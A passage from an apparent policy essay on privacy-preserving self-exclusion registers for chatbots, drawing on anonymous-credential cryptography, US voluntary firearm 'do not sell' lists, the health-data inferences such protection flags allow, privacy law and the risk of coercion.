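All these schemes need an issuer that gives each person only one credential. Henry and Goldberg point out that the issuer therefore has to collect identifying information about everyone and keep it in some form. That record is less alarming than a list of people in crisis because everyone would need a credential, so having one would reveal nothing about a person's health. The issuer never sees the secret key and can't tell who is on the list.

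*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes something similar for telling people apart from AI accounts. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, which they could use on many websites without the websites or the issuer being able to connect the visits. The paper favours having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person online. That is sensible for keeping out large numbers of fake accounts, since it hardly matters if a real person has three credentials. But it would seriously weaken self-exclusion, because someone could put one credential on the register and use another. To prevent this, the issuers would have to check applicants against each other's records, or the register would have to accept credentials from only one issuer.

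Existing documents could be a starting point. Rosenberg's thesis includes zk-creds, which turns a passport into an anonymous credential without help from the government that issued it. Proving that the holder is old enough to watch a video takes less than 150 milliseconds. But a renewed passport usually has a new number, and some people hold passports from two countries, so passports alone wouldn't guarantee one credential per person.

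The European Union's digital identity wallet is the most obvious candidate for a large-scale issuer. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026, and governments will already have checked the holders' identities. However, the standard wallet certificates use ordinary digital signatures, which look the same every time someone shows them. *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* (2024) urged the European Commission to adopt anonymous credentials instead.

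The regulation also makes the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. A chatbot that gave its full version only to wallet users would probably break that rule, so it would have to offer another way to prove absence. Each additional way would need to prevent duplicates just as strictly.

The Commission's age-check app, a simpler app related to the wallet, proves that someone is over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. The Commission published the design in July 2025 for member states to adapt, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first to test it. To prevent tracking, the app receives certificates in batches and uses each one only once. The certificates don't contain a lasting secret key that could go on a list, so the app in its current design can't prove that someone is absent from a list.

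The same techniques could support a cruder method, in which the issuer checks the register each day and gives people who aren't on it a batch of single-use certificates that expire the next day. Chatbot operators would learn only that a visitor had a valid certificate, and phones wouldn't have to do any heavy computing. But the issuer would find out who was on the register, which the stronger schemes prevent.

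Issuers face a similar problem when they must cancel lost or stolen credentials without making the others traceable. *Do You Need a Receipt?* (Edalatnejad, Faust and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this at the scale of a continent, and notes that existing methods often require a lot of computing from the user or the service.

### Lost phones, borrowed phones and other traces

If someone loses their phone, they lose the key that connects them to their entry. A replacement credential with a new key wouldn't match anything on the list, and the issuer couldn't transfer the protection because it wouldn't know which entry was theirs. An encrypted backup would solve this for people who had made one, but someone who wanted to escape the protection could claim they didn't have one.

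The issuer could instead make sure that the same person always gets the same key. The phone would disguise the person's national identity number, the issuer would apply a secret to the disguised number, and the phone would remove the disguise to get the key, much as in an oblivious lookup. A new phone would then recover the old key, so the old entry would still apply. But anyone who obtained the issuer's secret could work out a person's key from their identity number and check whether they were listed. Two or more organisations could each hold part of the secret, so that none could do this alone.

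Borrowing is harder to prevent, because a friend's phone will produce a valid proof. People could also sell proofs to strangers. Tying the key to the phone's security chip and asking for a fingerprint would make selling more difficult, and a daily limit on proofs would make it less profitable. Neither would stop a friend from unlocking their phone and handing it over.

The proof also hides a visitor's identity only if nothing else identifies them. The company can already see which account a logged-in user has, and if that account sends a valid proof every day until March and then stops, the company can guess why. As with a device signal, the guess would be less reliable if the protected version were popular. Visitors who don't log in still have a network address, which can point to a household. A relay run by a separate company could hide the address, provided the two companies didn't compare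 records.

Timing can reveal people too. If a new entry appears on the list a minute after someone contacts the register, anyone who sees both events can link the entry to that person. The register could instead publish new entries once a day, in a random order. The person's phone could stop sending proofs as soon as they signed up, so that they weren't left unprotected until the next update.

The cryptography cannot force a provider to act when a proof is missing. A regulator could test whether providers do so by adding its own credentials to the list and checking which version each chatbot provides when those credentials are used.

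Checking the proofs would cost providers very little. If a million users each start three conversations a day, the chatbot would check about 35 proofs a second on average. Rosenberg estimates that a server rented for about $10 a day can do that with SNARKBlock, even for a list of 16 million entries. Most of the computing happens on users' phones. Rosenberg ran his tests on an eight-core desktop computer, so an old phone could take much longer.

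No self-exclusion scheme in operation appears to use proofs like these. Gamstop, Spelpaus and BetStop all match identifying details. The closest technology in wide use is in Intel's processors. They can prove that they are genuine without revealing which chip they are, and Intel can revoke a chip if somebody steals its key. Henry and Goldberg say the method uses the same core idea as BLAC. According to Rosenberg, it also has the same weakness, because each proof takes longer as the list of revoked chips grows.

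## Stigma, exposure and the willingness to sign up

Even a list that nobody can read protects only the people who join it, and some may stay away if joining feels like admitting to a mental illness. The closest existing case is the voluntary "do not sell" list for firearms, which people join while they are well so that gun shops will refuse to sell to them. Anyone who learns that a person is on such a list can reasonably guess that the person has thought about suicide.

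Fredrick Vars, a law professor at the University of Alabama, came up with the idea in 2013. He has bipolar disorder and has at times considered suicide, according to The Trace (2019), a news site that covers gun violence. Washington passed the first such law in 2018, and Utah, Virginia, Delaware and Colorado have since passed their own.

### How the firearm lists work

Licensed gun dealers in the United States have to check buyers against the FBI's background check system. The state adds everyone on its voluntary list to that system, so if they try to buy a gun, the dealer gets the answer "deny". McInnis and colleagues point out that the system gives no reason for a denial, so the dealer can't tell someone on the voluntary list from someone with a criminal conviction.

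| | Washington | Virginia | Utah | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2019 | July 2021 | May 2021 | Portal due by the end of 2026 |
| How to join | On paper or electronically, through a county court clerk | By post or in person, through the state police | In person at a police agency, or through a health care provider | Online |
| When people can leave | They can ask after 7 days, and the state has up to 7 more to remove them | 21 days after they ask | They can ask after 30 or 90 days, and removal takes 3 working days | 30 days after they ask |
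| Employers | Can't require people to join | Can't discriminate over the list | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Courts | Can't consider the waiver | No specific rule | No specific rule | Can order the state to disclose it |

Virginia and Colorado delay every removal from the list, which is what a person needs if a crisis comes months after they signed up. Virginia's 21 days start when the police receive the request, however long the person has been on the list, and Colorado's 30 days work the same way. In Washington, the State Legislature's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights* only requires people to stay on the list for at least a week, after which they can revoke the waiver whenever they like. The police then have up to seven days to remove them, so someone who joined a year ago could be off the list as soon as an official processes the form.

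Utah lets people join its voluntary gun-restriction list for 180 days and ask to leave after 30, or join indefinitely and ask to leave after 90 days. In Washington, people can name a relative, clinician or friend for the state to contact if they try to buy a gun or ask to leave the list. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Act* (2025) allows several contacts and requires the state to alert those contacts within 24 hours.

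Virginia has the broadest protection against misuse. The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Voluntary Do Not Sell Firearms List* (2020) makes it a crime to ask whether someone is on the list for any reason except to check whether they may have a gun. It also bans discrimination in employment, health care, education, housing, insurance, contracts and government benefits. The ban covers people who are on the list, used to be on it or have never joined, so an insurer can't penalise someone for refusing to sign up.

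All four states destroy their records after a person leaves, but traces can remain elsewhere. A Utah health care provider who files a request has to keep a copy in the patient's health record, and the Utah Legislature (2025) doesn't require the provider to delete it later. Virginia confirms each enrolment by post, so a relative could open the letter.

Joining can also mean giving up guns the person owns. The Washington State House of Representatives' *Clarifying waiver of firearm rights* (2023) explains that the FBI would accept waivers into its system only if state law restricted the person's gun rights. Washington then made it an infraction for people on its list to have a gun, with a fine of up to $25 per gun. In Virginia, possession by someone on the list is a misdemeanour under the Code of Virginia's *Purchase, possession, or transportation of firearm*. Utah also forbids people on its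 list to have guns, while Colorado's act restricts only buying.

### How many people have joined

Before any state had a Do Not Sell list for guns, Vars surveyed 200 psychiatric patients at three clinical sites in Alabama, and 46% said they were willing to sign up. The University of Alabama School of Law's *Study Supports Do Not Sell Voluntary Waiting Period for Gun Sales* took this as a sign that many patients at risk would use such a list. Because the sample was small, the true share among similar patients could be anywhere from about 39% to 53%.

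Actual enrolment has been tiny. None of the states appears to publish regular counts, so the figures come mostly from journalists who asked officials:

| Date | State | People on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Washington | 3 |
| July 2020 | Washington | 13 |
| July 2022 | Utah | 5 |
| August 2022 | Virginia | 24 |
| 2024 | Three states together | At least 130 |
| 17 June 2025 | Virginia | 56 |

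Both Virginia figures are from *A Reality Check on 'Do-Not-Sell' Lists*, published by the gun-rights opinion site Bearing Arms. The writer, who opposes the lists, got the figures from the state police, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. The 2024 total is from KUNC's *Colorado’s ‘do not sell’ firearms registry on pace to go live* (2026), and the Utah figure and Washington's 2020 figure are from KSL's *Most gun deaths in Utah are suicides*.

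Virginia has about 6.9 million adults, so roughly one in 120,000 was on the list in June 2025. If even one adult in a thousand resembled the Alabama patients, and 46% of those adults had joined, the list would have had more than 3,000 names.

### Why so few

The survey described the list to patients before asking for a yes or no. Outside the survey, people have to hear about the list first, and most probably haven't. When Washington's list was five months old, The Trace asked the law's sponsor, the state courts and the State Patrol who was responsible for publicising it, and got conflicting answers. Gun dealers were supposed to offer the forms, but one shop owner hadn't heard of them until the reporter got in touch.

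Virginia's legislators tried to avoid this problem by requiring medical licensing boards, in their bill, to tell members about the list (The Trace, 2020). This doesn't seem to have worked. When Barks, Frattaroli and Nestadt surveyed psychiatrists in Virginia, over 90% of respondents were unaware of the law, although over 80% agreed that it was useful for preventing suicide. *Mitigating Firearm Suicide with Trusted Messengers in Health Care* (Ulrich and Devaney, 2025) concludes that states need to train clinicians when they pass such laws.

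Even clinicians who know about a list may not raise the subject. A 2022 survey, *Household firearm access, storage, perceptions, and discussions among U.S. military veterans*, found that 75–85% of veterans would be willing to change their access to guns if they were thinking about suicide, but only 12.9% said a health care provider had ever asked about it. Washington encourages clinicians to discuss the waiver with patients only when they think it could reduce an imminent danger, which leaves out the calm months when a patient is best able to decide.

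Inconvenient procedures also deter sign-ups. Utah's list originally required people to print a form and hand it to a police officer, which the list's own sponsor called too burdensome. After Washington added an online option, registrations there rose by more than 50%, according to KUNC. But they rose from a very low starting point, and awareness may have been growing anyway, so paperwork can't explain a gap of thousands.

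Fear of exposure is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have asked people why they didn't join. Evan Goldstein, a health policy researcher at the University of Utah, told KSL that having to admit suicidal thoughts to a stranger could put people off. The veterans' answers fit this, with 88% willing to discuss guns with a relative but only 72% with a health care provider. Some gun owners may also distrust any government list. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm told its supporters that getting off these lists had proved "exceedingly difficult". Few people have joined Virginia's list despite its strong privacy rules, but that may be because many haven't heard of it.

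Gambling registers suggest that many people will sign up despite shame, since gambling problems carry a stigma too. More than 600,000 people are on Gamstop, or roughly one British adult in 90. BetStop users' reluctance to name a supporter suggests that shame may still affect how people use a register. Enrolment figures also can't show how many people shame kept from joining.

Ignorance of the law is therefore the best explanation for the near-empty firearm lists. Most people rarely think about buying a gun, whereas gamblers come across gambling constantly. Chatbots are closer to gambling in this respect, since a provider could offer a protection to every user at sign-up and let them set it in a minute. That would remove two obstacles, ignorance and difficult forms. Exposure might then become the main one, because a chatbot would check for a protection at every conversation, while a gun dealer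 checks the list only when someone tries to buy a gun.

### Who could find out

A protection flag is any record or signal showing that a person has chosen a protection. Different people could learn about it in different ways:

| Who | How they might find out | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | It receives the flag | Apply the protection, but also guess at an illness or refuse service |
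| Advertiser | The provider shares its data | Target the person with treatments or unrestricted chatbots |
| Insurer | It asks applicants or buys data | Refuse life or disability cover, or charge more |
| Court | It orders the provider to hand over records | Treat the flag as evidence in a custody dispute |
| Family | They see a setting or receive an alert | Offer help, or stop trusting the person's judgement |
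| Coercive partner | They demand to see the settings | Control the person or discredit them |

The provider usually learns much more from the conversations than from the flag, but a company can sort, copy and sell the flag more easily because it is a single value rather than a long, ambiguous text.

### What a flag implies

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's million users have a particular condition, and 20% of those people set a flag, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) The flag then covers 4,000 people with the condition and 4,900 without it. Bayes' theorem, which shows how new evidence changes a probability, gives the chance that someone with the flag has the condition:

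(0.02 × 0.20) ÷ (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 45%

An insurer that saw the flag could infer a close to 50% chance that the person was ill. If the same flag also controlled popular features such as break reminders, and 10% of people without the condition set it, only 4,000 of the 102,000 people with the flag would have the condition, and the chance would fall to 4%.

That is still double the 2% in the whole population, and someone who already suspects an illness can combine the flag with other evidence. People with the condition are 40 times as likely as others to set the narrow flag, but only twice as likely to set the broad one. If an employer already put the chance that an employee had the condition at 50%, based on evidence otherwise unrelated to the flag, the narrow flag would raise that chance to 98% and the broad one to 67%.

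### Flags meant for everyone

The example strongly supports offering the same protections to everyone, for many reasons. A common flag also makes its sender harder to single out, as with device signals, and more of the people who need it most might set it. If 46% of people with the condition set the broad flag, matching the Alabama survey, it would cover 9,200 of them instead of 4,000. The chance that someone with the flag had the condition would rise only to about 9%.

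But mixing works only if each level of protection has many ordinary users. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 people with the condition choose the strictest level, and only 2,000 of the 98,000 others do. Anyone at that level has a 60% chance of having the condition, even though the flag as a whole is common.

The best remedy is to define protections by chatbot behaviour that many people would want. Few users without a history of psychosis would choose a rule called "don't agree that people are plotting against me", but many students, managers and others who want honest criticism of, say, a business plan might choose "don't flatter me, and challenge claims I can't support". A midnight cut-off could appeal both to parents of young children and to people whose manic episodes begin with lost sleep.

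One objection is that a diluted flag gives the chatbot less information. If a user writes that they haven't slept for three days and can finally see the pattern, a chatbot might respond more carefully if the flag indicated a 45% chance of bipolar disorder than if it indicated a 4% chance. If a provider offered extra help to everyone with the narrow flag, about one in two would have the condition. With the broad flag, about one in 25 would, and many of the people offered help would find the attention puzzling or insulting.

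This is a real loss for any protection that relies on guessing who is ill, but it matters much less when the flag is an instruction from the user. A chatbot can stop flattering someone without knowing why they asked, just as a barman can stop serving a customer at the customer's own request without knowing the reason. People who want the chatbot to recognise their own warning signs could still share those with one service they trust, accepting more exposure in return for more tailored help. Other users wouldn't have to make the same choice.

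### How health-data law would treat it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Data can qualify even if it reveals an illness only indirectly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' orders were health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. The court set no numerical threshold. A flag that implied a 45% chance of illness might well count as health data, but it is much less clear whether one that implied a 4% chance would.

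Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers many businesses that the main federal health privacy law doesn't. It protects information that a company can reasonably link to someone and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes conclusions a company draws from other data, so a provider that used an ordinary-looking flag to work out who had bipolar disorder would be handling health data.

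Under the Act, a company can collect such data with consent, or when it needs the data to provide something the person has asked for. The second ground should cover applying a protection. The company needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and to sell it needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and lasts no more than a year. Individuals can sue, which gives companies more reason to comply.

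The Act suits self-chosen protections poorly in two ways. First, it gives people the right to have their health data deleted, normally within 45 days. A removal delay of a few days might be compatible with that, but someone in a manic episode could use a deletion request to end a six-month term early, much as they could by withdrawing consent in Europe. Second, the Act exempts government agencies, so a state-run register would need its own privacy rules, as the firearm lists have.

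Dilution makes a flag more ordinary, which also weakens the legal argument that it is health data. A provider might then feel free to share it like any other setting. It would be safer for the law to protect the flag regardless of what it implies. Virginia's ban on discrimination is a good model because it applies to the list itself, so nobody has to prove that being on it reveals an illness.

### When somebody else wants the limit

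A protection can also become a way to control someone. Virginia makes it a crime to enrol another person by giving false information, and all four states verify identity. These rules stop someone from signing up in their partner's place, but an identity check can't show whether a person signed up freely. Someone could insist that their partner join a firearm list, or turn on a chatbot protection, as proof that they accept they are ill.

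Utah requires patients who go through a health care provider to complete the forms in the provider's presence, which gives the provider a chance to speak to them alone. Moving sign-up entirely online would probably bring in more people but remove that chance. A chatbot could ask users during sign-up whether anyone is pressuring them, but a partner might be reading the screen.

Alerts to a named contact can make coercion worse. If an abusive partner is the contact, Washington and Colorado will tell them that the person wants to leave the list. In Washington, a victim could replace the partner before asking to leave, because the law lets people change their contact and doesn't require the clerk to tell the previous one. But someone in a manic episode could also replace the friend who would have noticed something was wrong. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact notifies a contact who is removed, which would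 alert the friend but would also alert an abusive partner and put the victim in danger.

If people could end the protection immediately by reporting coercion, a person in crisis could make the same claim. A provider could keep some subjects open at every level, including domestic abuse, legal advice and emergency help, which would reduce the harm of coercion while leaving the protection in place. A partner who imposed a limit then couldn't use it to stop the other person from asking how to get away.
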